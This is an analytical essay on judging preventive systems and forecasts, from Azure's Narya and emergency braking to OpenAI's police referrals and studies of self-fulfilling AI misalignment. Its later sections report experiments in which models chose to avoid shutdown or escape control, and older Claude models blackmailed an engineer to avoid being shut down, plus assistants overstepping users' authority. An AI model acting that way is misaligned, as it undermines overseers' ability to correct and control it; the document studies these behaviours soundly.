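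This standard can excuse a bad rule. Suppose a city evacuates whenever a forecast reaches a certain level, each evacuation costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, and only one in 20 of these forecasts comes true. After 20 evacuations, the city has on average spent twice as much as it has saved. A reviewer who looked at each evacuation separately would still find that officials had followed the rule every time. Agencies may prefer vague or overcautious rules because these protect their staff from blame.

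Somebody therefore also has to judge the rule, which requires looking at the outcomes of many evacuations. If warnings came true one time in five, which would easily justify the evacuations, the city would still have a 33 per cent chance of five false alarms in a row. The chance of no more than one flood in 20 evacuations would be only about 7 per cent, so a record that poor would be good reason to suspect the rule. The people who wrote the rule should answer for its record, and the official on duty should answer only for whether she followed it, unless she had clear evidence that the rule was wrong.

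Flood warnings can be judged by counting the floods that follow, because evacuating a town doesn't affect whether the river floods. Patrols may prevent the crimes they are meant to address, so to judge a rule for patrols, a police chief would also need a holdout group of streets where the rule called for a patrol but none was sent.

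## AI systems that act before harm occurs

AI systems that act before harm occurs differ greatly in how often they act, and this largely determines what anyone can learn about them. A police chief can leave some streets without a patrol for comparison because officers go out every night. Similarly, a cloud company deals with so many suspect servers that it can leave some alone to see what happens. An AI company that reports a few hundred users to the police each quarter has far fewer cases and risks much more by leaving any unreported. A company that withholds a dangerous model may make that decision only once, so it may have no other cases to compare.

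### Servers that are about to fail

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, runs customers' software on virtual machines, many of which share one physical server, or node. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes a node that the company's software gave a 70 per cent chance of failing. Nobody acted on the warning, and the node crashed 31 hours later, taking 17 virtual machines offline, including one placed on it after the warning.

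At first, Microsoft handled all such warnings the same way. It stopped placing new virtual machines on the node and tried to move the existing ones while they kept running (live migration). After seven days, it forcibly moved any that remained, which interrupted customers, and sent the node for repair. If the warning was false, the forced move interrupted customers unnecessarily.

In June 2019 Microsoft began using Narya, a system that can choose at random among several responses to a warning. In some tests, one of the options is to do nothing. Levy and colleagues count how often customers' machines are interrupted afterwards, including interruptions on the nodes that the machines moved to, so that they still count problems that have only moved. A node that gets a second warning during a test stays in its original group. The count starts when the response is chosen rather than when it begins,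 because some actions take days to start and interruptions during the delay would otherwise be left out.

The tests produced several surprises:

| Warning | What Microsoft compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blobcache error, which can have a harmless cause | Removing the node after seven days, or returning it to service if it still worked | Returning nodes to service cut interruptions from this fault by about half once Microsoft adopted it everywhere |
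| Disk controller error | Blocking new machines and moving the old ones, or doing nothing | No clear benefit at first, then about 28 per cent fewer interruptions |
| Disk controller error, second test | Adding a quick restart that preserves customers' machines | The restart failed on all 51 nodes that tried it |
| Input/output timeout | Blocking new machines and moving the old ones, or doing nothing | Doing nothing looked better at first, but acting was consistently better from late March 2020 |

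Across nine such tests in March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by 26 per cent compared with the old fixed policy. Always choosing the best action would have reduced them by 35 per cent. This comparison measures the gain from choosing better responses, not how much Microsoft gains by acting on predictions at all.

The old policy can also be a poor baseline. In the summer of 2020, a firmware update caused one rule to flag many healthy nodes. Narya's estimated savings jumped because the old policy would have disrupted all the customers on those nodes. But engineers would probably have corrected the old policy had it still been in use, so Levy and colleagues also published a lower, corrected figure. As with the ozone simulation, an estimate of what would have happened without the action should include what people would have done instead.

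Microsoft's technicians can examine a suspect node, which gives the company another advantage over a police force. Levy and colleagues count a warning as correct if the node failed from the suspected fault, or if Narya acted in time and a later diagnosis confirmed the fault. By this measure, 79 per cent of warnings were correct, and the system predicted 51 per cent of failures. A confirmed fault is good evidence that the danger was real, though a worn disk might have lasted another month without intervention.

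A successor system has been running since 2024. *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, by Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, reports that the system has reduced reboots by more than 36 per cent and still relies partly on randomised tests. *Deoxys* (2024) describes another Microsoft system, which learns which response to choose from past records alone. This avoids giving some customers a worse response for the sake of a test, but it works only if the records include everything that influenced both the earlier choices and the failures.

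### Silent running

Before letting a system act, its owner can run it silently, so that it only records what it would have done. The owner then checks whether the predicted harm follows. The cost and loss rule requires R, the share of warnings followed by an event, and a silent run gives an undistorted estimate of R because the system has not changed the outcome. Mohler and colleagues used silent tests to compare crime forecasts for the same reason.

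An accurate warning can come too late to be of much use, and a silent run won't reveal this because nobody acts on the warning. The disk controller error is an example. Levy and colleagues found in past records that 85 per cent of nodes with this error failed within seven days, so a silent run would have supported acting on it. But most of the failures came within hours, and by then the disk was often too damaged for live migration to work. The benefit that eventually appeared came mainly from keeping new machines off the node and avoiding repeated failures.

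Silent running also can't show the damage done by needless action, because the system doesn't act, or how people will change their behaviour once they expect it to step in. If an older safeguard is still working, the new system's warnings will look like false alarms whenever the older one prevents the harm.

A lottery that includes "do nothing" as an option avoids most of these problems, because the system then runs silently on some cases while acting on others. Microsoft keeps running such lotteries after it has found the best response. Levy and colleagues found that reserving 5 to 10 per cent of cases for exploration worked best. Without this exploration, they might have kept ignoring the input/output timeouts even after acting on them became, for reasons they never discovered, the better choice.

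Narya also uses bandit algorithms, which gradually send more cases to the response that seems best. Its developers estimate that, in February and March 2020, this would have prevented a further 14 per cent of interruptions compared with lotteries with fixed odds. They weighted each recorded case by one divided by the probability of the response it received, the same correction that Chen, Kash and colleagues use in decision markets. They could do this only because Narya records that probability every time.

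### Cars that brake by themselves

Automatic emergency braking stops a car when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver hasn't reacted. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, compared cars that had the system with the same models without it. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front 50 per cent less often. In 2025 a partnership of carmakers and the American government reported a reduction in these crashes of 46 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023.

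These are not randomised trials, and people who pay extra for a safety feature may drive more carefully. But the effect is large and has appeared in several datasets, so the feature probably causes most of it.

Cicchino also found that cars with the full system were struck from behind 20 per cent more often, perhaps because they stop more sharply, sometimes for no good reason. Suppose a group of cars without the system would hit another car from behind ten times and be hit from behind ten times. With the system, the figures would be 5 and 12, so total crashes would fall from 20 to 17. That is a fall of 15 per cent, much smaller than the 50 per cent fall in crashes where they hit the car in front. The increase in being struck from behind should shrink as more of the cars behind get automatic brakes.

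Crash records usually omit needless stops that cause no crash. The 2024 US safety rule on automatic emergency braking therefore includes two tests for false braking, in which a car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. These are useful minimum checks, but a car could pass both and still brake for a shadow under a bridge. The manufacturer could learn more by saving the sensor data from every automatic stop. The car's speed and its distance from objects ahead show whether it would have hit something if nobody had braked, but not whether the driver was about to brake anyway.

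### Assistants that act unasked

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, AI agents that keep working when nobody is giving them instructions. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the company extended them to its cheaper Plus subscription on 2 December. Between requests, a dot reads the user's connected apps and looks for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes the company's example of a tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it.

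Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) reports that dots do background research with read-only access and ask for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can set their own rules and that a separate check takes place before a dot acts.

Approvals overstate how well the suggestions work, because some users would have remembered the invoice anyway. A company with millions of users could easily estimate how many by withholding a random few per cent of its low-stakes suggestions. The information is worth some late invoices, but the company should not withhold reminders about medicines.

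Researchers have so far evaluated unprompted help mostly in simulations. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented ten models with 400 invented situations, such as a planned trip for which supplies were missing. A model could stay silent, draw attention to something, prepare a step or carry it out. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses and rejected 3,575. Of the rejected responses, 61 per cent were too early or went further than the evidence or the user's authority allowed.

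| Model | Stayed silent | Wrongly silent | Too early | Went too far | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.6% | 9.6% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 41.5% |

All the percentages are shares of a model's 800 responses, and one response can be both too early and excessive. Qwen3.8-27B never stayed silent when it should have helped, but only because it almost never stayed silent. A developer who counted only missed chances to help would rank it first. Other models stayed silent more often but were not always right to do so. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right about three-quarters of the times it stayed silent, and Qwen3.5-9B about half.

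The annotators judged each response using only what had happened up to that moment, which protects the scores from outcome bias. But the researchers designed every situation to include a need for help. Most moments in an ordinary day require no help, so an assistant with the same habits would probably interrupt needlessly far more often than these percentages indicate.

*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) tested assistants that watch a video and speak up when they have something useful to contribute. When the assistants had only a general role to follow, the new system made 0.18 false interventions a minute, compared with 7.65 for the closest competing system. Even the lower rate amounts to about 11 needless interruptions an hour.

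Whether an interruption is needless can also depend on the person. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests phone assistants in the same situation with four simulated users who have different habits. The right response might be to order coffee for one, ask another first and leave a third alone. The benchmark also tests whether an assistant stops after the user says no. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, now a fairly old model, 80 per cent of the failures on these tasks came from intervening when it shouldn't have or doing nothing when it should have acted.

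*PRISM* (2026) applies something close to the cost and loss rule to such decisions. Its assistant estimates the chance that the user needs help and the chance that the user will accept it. It speaks only if the chance of acceptance is above a threshold, which depends on the chance of need and on how bad false alarms are relative to misses. This seems the right approach, but somebody still has to decide how bad an interruption is. Studies use different tasks and measures, and *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025), a review, warns that their results are not directly comparable.

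### A banned account in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Police said about 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

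OpenAI explained its decision not to alert the police in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). At the time, the company reported users only if it saw "credible and imminent planning" of violence, and it judged that this account did not meet that standard. Some employees had wanted to report the account to the police, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*.

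The letter also says that OpenAI had loosened its criteria several months earlier. A case can now qualify even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account. OpenAI admitted that the killer had opened a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed. It promised to improve that system, review its detection thresholds periodically and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

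The new criteria would catch the old case, which is reassuring but weak evidence that they are good criteria. Loosening any rule makes it more likely to catch a known attacker. Judging the change also requires knowing how many other accounts from June 2025 OpenAI would have referred to the police under the new criteria, and how many of their owners have harmed nobody since. OpenAI could work this out from its records, if it has kept them.

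David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that the attack "could have been prevented", according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. Whether he is right depends largely on what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack. Jeong (2026), a Korean lawyer's analysis of the case, notes that nobody has yet proved that a report would have stopped the shooter.

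### Ten thousand false referrals

Attackers are so rare among the users of a popular chatbot that even a very accurate detector can flag mostly harmless people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A detector catches 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other users. It will flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1 per cent of those flagged are attackers.

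Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms. If they recognise 80 per cent of the flagged attackers and dismiss 99 per cent of the others, they will refer 72 attackers and 100 harmless people to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes such a process, in which trained staff read flagged conversations in context and investigate a small share in more depth. But at half an hour per flag, reviewing 10,090 flags would take about 5,000 hours. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

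OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It did not give the number of arrests or the countries involved. It also gave no earlier figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the looser criteria have led to more referrals. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

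Most referrals will be followed by no attack whatever their quality. Return to the invented billion users, leave out the human reviewers, and compare a detector that works well with one that finds no attackers at all:

| | Detector finds 90 attackers and police stop them all | Detector finds no attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | About 10,090 | About 10,000 |
| Attacks by people referred | 0 | 0 |
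| Attacks by everybody else | 10 | 100 |

The people who were referred commit no attacks in either case. The cases differ only among the people who were not referred, and interpreting that difference requires knowing that 100 attacks were coming. In practice, that number is unknown and changes from year to year.

Individual cases are no easier to judge. In March 2026 a 25-year-old bank analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to Park (2026), a Korean news report, he described waiting for her in a car park and claimed to have bought several guns. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer says he never owned a gun. The referral may have saved the woman's life, or he may never have acted on his threats, and his guilty plea doesn't show which.

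In a second, similar case that OpenAI cites, Rijo reports that Brazilian police held a farmer for 54 days after the company passed on conversations about killing his eight-year-old son. The farmer's lawyer denies that his client is guilty.

Police findings can help show whether a referral averted an attack, much as a diagnosis helps show whether a suspect server would have failed. A referral is far more likely to have averted an attack if the police find a loaded gun and a written timetable than if they find an empty house. A useful safety report would therefore count how many referrals led to evidence of a planned attack, and how many led the police to conclude that there was no danger.

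Randomly withholding referrals is not a serious option. Suppose 1 per cent of the people referred would otherwise attack someone, and a referral halves that risk. By the formula used earlier for police patrols, a trial would need about 4,700 people in each group and, at 800 cases a year, would take about 12 years. OpenAI would have to withhold referrals for about 4,700 people, expecting about 47 of them to attack someone.

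The company now has more incentive to report users. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counts 30 new cases over Tumbler Ridge, and Jeong reports another from the government of British Columbia. If the company misses an attacker, the victims' families can sue, but someone the police visit needlessly may never learn what prompted the visit. Giansante notes that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to report such users, and Eby wants a national minimum threshold for reporting. A common threshold would make the companies' records easier to compare, but lawmakers should account for the harm to people wrongly reported when they set it.

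### Withholding a model

A company that withholds a model because it expects misuse may have no comparable release to check that prediction against. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a small version first, then larger ones in stages. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

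In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full-sized GPT-2, the researchers Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own copy of it. Anyone could have misused the copy from then on, but no wave of fake news followed. This suggests that the absence of misuse after August owed little to OpenAI's delay. The copy's release is weaker evidence about the first six months of the delay, when few people knew how to use such a model and platforms had no experience of detecting its output.

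In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The organisations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The group found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

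This review tests the first half of Anthropic's forecast, that the model could do unusual damage. No test of the model can show the other half, that people would have used it to do so. The seven months still give a rough limit to what withholding the model could achieve. If other developers stayed on the trend, they would have models about as good at exploiting flaws by around November.

Analysts could then look at what criminals do with those models, as they could with the copy of GPT-2. But the results would be harder to interpret this time, because if Project Glasswing works, the most important software will already be repaired when the other models arrive. A year with few attacks could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger or that the repairs removed it, as with the year 2000 bug.

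Anthropic soon made a model of this class generally available. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This replaced one large decision about whether to release the model with many small ones about individual requests, which are easier to evaluate. The company can count how often the safeguards are triggered and have experts check a sample of the requests for needless refusals.

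### Records to fix in advance

For all of these systems, later evaluation depends on records that nobody can reconstruct afterwards. The most useful ones are these:

| What to record before the outcome is known | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The predicted event, its probability and the date by which it should happen | Checking the forecast without moving the goalposts |
| The version of the model and the threshold in force | Telling a change in the world from a change in the system |
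| Every case considered, including those where nobody acted | Counting misses, and testing a new threshold on old cases |
| The options available, the one chosen and its probability of being chosen | Estimating what a different policy would have achieved |
| The time of the decision, and any later override | Starting the count at the same point for every option |
| Where and for how long to look for harm | Noticing harm that has only moved or come later |
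| What would count as a needless action, and its cost | Including the people whom false alarms affect |

Narya already records much of this, including the probability of each action. Among studies of assistants, *ProactBench* (2026) fixes its scoring rules before the assistant answers, so that the answer can't influence them.

For decisions as serious as a police referral, Jeong argues that companies should also decide in advance who makes the call and by what criteria, and record the reasons in a form that nobody can alter later. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the plaintiffs say that the safety team recommended telling the police and that managers overruled it, while OpenAI denies that the executives named in the suits were involved. A sealed record from June 2025 could have settled this dispute.

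Jeong also points out a perverse incentive. A company that searches for dangerous users may carry more legal responsibility than one that never looks, and good records make it easier to sue. If lawmakers want companies to keep good records, they could give some legal protection to those that follow a published rule and record their decisions honestly, including those that turn out badly.

A company that withholds a model has only one case, so it should record its predictions in more detail. Anthropic could have stated in April what kinds of attack it expected once other developers had models as capable as Mythos Preview, how many it expected within a year, and how much it expected the repairs to reduce that number. If the attacks never came, outsiders could at least compare that result with the company's forecast.

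## Predictions about AI that may fulfil or defeat themselves

If Anthropic had published a list of the attacks it expected, the list would probably have ended up in the training data of later models. Language models learn from huge quantities of web text, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this text learns to expect bad behaviour from AI, and then behaves badly when someone addresses it as an AI. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. (A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend.)

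### Training on good and bad examples

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which is small by current standards. The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used keywords to remove most documents about AI, about 9 per cent of the total. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of specially written documents, such as invented news articles and film plots. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

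The test consists of 4,174 invented situations, each with two options. The misaligned option typically helps an AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or escape control. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned option.

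| Text about AI in the training data | Score on questions with matching documents | Score on questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The score in the middle column probably did not fall from 45 to 9 per cent merely because the model had learned the answers. For each question in that column, the researchers had generated roughly 2,800 documents of each kind about an AI in a similar situation. But the score fell just as sharply on the questions in the last column, for which they had written no documents.

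The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because they raised the score by only 6 points on the matched questions and not at all on the others. A model that picked at random would score 50 per cent, so the first model's 45 per cent may reflect near-random choices more than any expectation that AI behaves badly. The second model gives better evidence that ordinary web text does some harm, because removing the text about AI lowered both scores by at least 14 points.

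Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model scored 34 per cent and the one with good examples 9 per cent, so the gap between them had shrunk from 36 points to 25. But the model with bad examples now scored better than the first model, which is the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away once a model has seen plenty of it.

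Since the models' training data differed mainly in its text about AI, the experiment is good evidence that such text can affect behaviour. But Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each condition, so they could not measure how much the scores would vary by chance. Most of their documents also described what an AI did in some situation rather than predicting what AI would do. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment whose documents were closer to forecasts. Training on documents stating that language models often exploit flaws in how their tasks are scored made models do this more, and training on documents stating the reverse made them do it less.

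### Larger models and later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. After long training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the good and bad documents still made a small difference to the model's answers on Tice and colleagues' questions. In more realistic conversations, models trained on either kind of document behaved about equally well, and at least as well as a model trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, their behaviour did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents mainly made alignment more prominent as a subject, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. That could also explain why bad examples seemed to help in the smaller models.

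Anthropic had more success with different documents. In a fictional test, some of its older models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that the models' safety training did not cover such situations, so the models relied on expectations about AI from web text, probably from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

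Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefit of the documents about principles persisted through later training. That training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, which may explain part of the difference. The role of science fiction is still only suspected, because nobody has removed science fiction from a large model's training data and checked whether the blackmail stops.

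*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows that later training can easily undo the effect. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model with 110 billion parameters on a large collection of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both methods gave the same answer. When the methods later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the second stage with 164 of the examples changed to favour the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter.

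Text about AI therefore seems to matter most when later training doesn't specify the right behaviour. This makes good examples an unreliable safeguard, but developers can probably override bad expectations where they know to look for them. It also gives people who fear AI little reason to stop publishing warnings. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples to ordinary web text worked far better than removing the text about AI.

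### Warnings and races

The question about designing a successor comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and enormously speeds up progress. According to Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, the United States and China race to get there first, and each government nationalises its efforts. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* says that the scenario's web page received nearly a million visits and that US Vice President JD Vance reportedly read it.

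A forecast like this could speed up the race it describes. Suppose each of two governments will race if it thinks the other probably will, and not otherwise. If both trust a forecast that a race is likely, both will race and the forecast will come true, as with the newspaper and the bank run. A trusted forecast that a race is unlikely would also come true, because neither would race. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet.

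AI 2027 says in a footnote, quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, that some people mix prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". The critic SE Gyges objects that many of the scenario's shaky assumptions would be worth a fortune to OpenAI if they were true, so the scenario resembles a pitch to investors. The footnote doesn't answer this objection, because a forecast can have unintended effects, as when Merton's depositors caused a bank failure they did not want.

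There is some testimony that warnings about AI have sped up its development. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity, had probably done more to accelerate powerful AI than anyone else. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was well placed to know why OpenAI was founded, but he also had a motive to embarrass a critic. Even if he was right, other people might have founded similar companies a year or two later.

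Little evidence supports the claim that *AI 2027* sped up a race between governments. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, two and a half years before the scenario appeared, so the scenario can't have started their rivalry. It could have intensified the rivalry, but a million visits and one famous reader don't show that it changed what its readers did.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, hopes it will help prevent the outcome it describes. The wiki page *ai 2027* quotes him on "neuralese", a way for AI systems to reason in a form that people cannot read. He hopes that researchers who consider using it will think, "isn't this the decision that doomed humanity in that AI 2027 thing?" His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo stresses that the scenario is not a prophecy, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, and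 it has an alternative ending in which governments intervene.

The two endings of *AI 2027*, a race and a slowdown, amount to a conditional forecast without probabilities. People will see at most one of them happen, and they already disagree about how realistic each one is. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from an institute that has long warned about powerful AI, calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and says the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". If the post is right, a modest slowdown prompted by the scenario might not prevent the disaster.

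If 2027 passes without a disaster, critics may call the scenario alarmist and supporters may say that the warning worked. The scenario may also have been too early. By mid-2025, Kokotajlo had moved his median estimate to around 2030. The hope about neuralese is easier to check than the scenario as a whole because it concerns a particular design decision. If companies keep records of why they accept or reject the technique, historians could find out whether anyone cited the scenario, much as they used minutes to learn what Israel's leaders believed in 1973. A citation would still not prove that the researchers would have decided differently without the scenario.

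### When everyone asks the same forecaster

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which people and machines forecast current events. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate Metaculus comparison that summer, in which a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. Four of the professionals individually did better than every AI system.

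Contest entries have little effect on the events they predict. Metaculus (2026) offers 5,000 dollars in prizes for the autumn cup, and no government is likely to change its plans because of one entry. But people have begun using AI forecasts to bet their own money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander reports a start-up founder's claim that his AI had turned 35 dollars into 2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Bets that large can move the market's prices, which other people read as forecasts.

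An error that barely affects a forecaster's score in a contest can do great damage once many people rely on the forecaster. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and its customers will withdraw their money if they hear a figure above 10 per cent. In a contest, an AI that forecasts 12 per cent adds only about 0.005 to its expected squared error, which would be 0.0475 even if it gave the correct figure of 5 per cent. If most of the customers ask the same AI whether their savings are safe, the same forecast starts a run. The bank fails, and 12 per cent then looks too low. Human advisers make errors of this size too, but they are less likely to all make the same error on the same day.

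Harford (2026) points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and finds it "not wholly reassuring" that some of the world's most powerful companies will control the AI systems that make them. A company whose forecasts influence elections or share prices could gain from biased answers, and a high score in a forecasting contest would not show how its system behaves when the company has something at stake.

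Good advice also depends on conditional forecasts. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a well-known forecasting benchmark, found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought AI had improved but was still behind the best human forecasters on such questions, though they had no up-to-date measurement.

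Even an accurate answer to a conditional question may not show what a decision would cause. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the American economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes because a bad economy would help the Democrats win, not because their victory would damage the economy.

The institute is trying to separate these abilities with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can observe both of Holland's potential outcomes. They can also replay each version many times to measure how often each outcome occurs. They could study performative forecasts the same way, by showing players a forecast in some replays and hiding it in others. A game is much simpler than an economy, but a forecaster that can't predict how players react to its forecasts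 is unlikely to predict how depositors react.

Forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress even without such complications. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did so within months. A forecast that is too low can affect events as much as an alarming one, because a government that trusts it will see little reason to prepare.

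### Consistency checks

People cannot wait until 2040 to judge a forecaster's predictions about that year. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) test whether a forecaster's answers to related questions fit together. If exactly one of two candidates can win and the forecaster gives each a 60 per cent chance, at least one answer is wrong, whoever wins. A trader could sell the forecaster a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents, pay out one dollar on the winner and keep 20 cents. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit such a trader could guarantee.

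They used ten checks. One of them compares three probabilities that must satisfy

P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B)

Models that did better on this check also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Other checks were less useful. The simplest, whether the chances a model gives for an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent, had a correlation of 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. The study covered only a small group of models from 2024, and more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for some of the correlation.

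A forecaster can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built one that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It did better on the checks it had adjusted for, but not reliably on other checks or on real outcomes. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question passes several of the checks without using any information about the questions. It would fail the check described above, which requires an answer of 25 per cent, half of 50.

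Consistency checks are useful for early action because they also cover decisions nobody takes. Suppose a forecaster gives a town the two figures from the trigger example, 80 per cent without action and 10 per cent with it, and puts the chance that the town will act at 90 per cent. The overall chance must then be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80, or 17 per cent. If the forecaster puts the overall chance at 30 per cent instead, its answers contradict each other, and the town can tell before anything happens.

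But if the forecaster wrongly puts the chance without action at 20 per cent and the overall chance at 11 per cent, it passes the check. A forecaster that lied about the danger could also pass by adjusting its other answers to match. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, models' profit-based scores on this kind of check correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.20 and −0.11).
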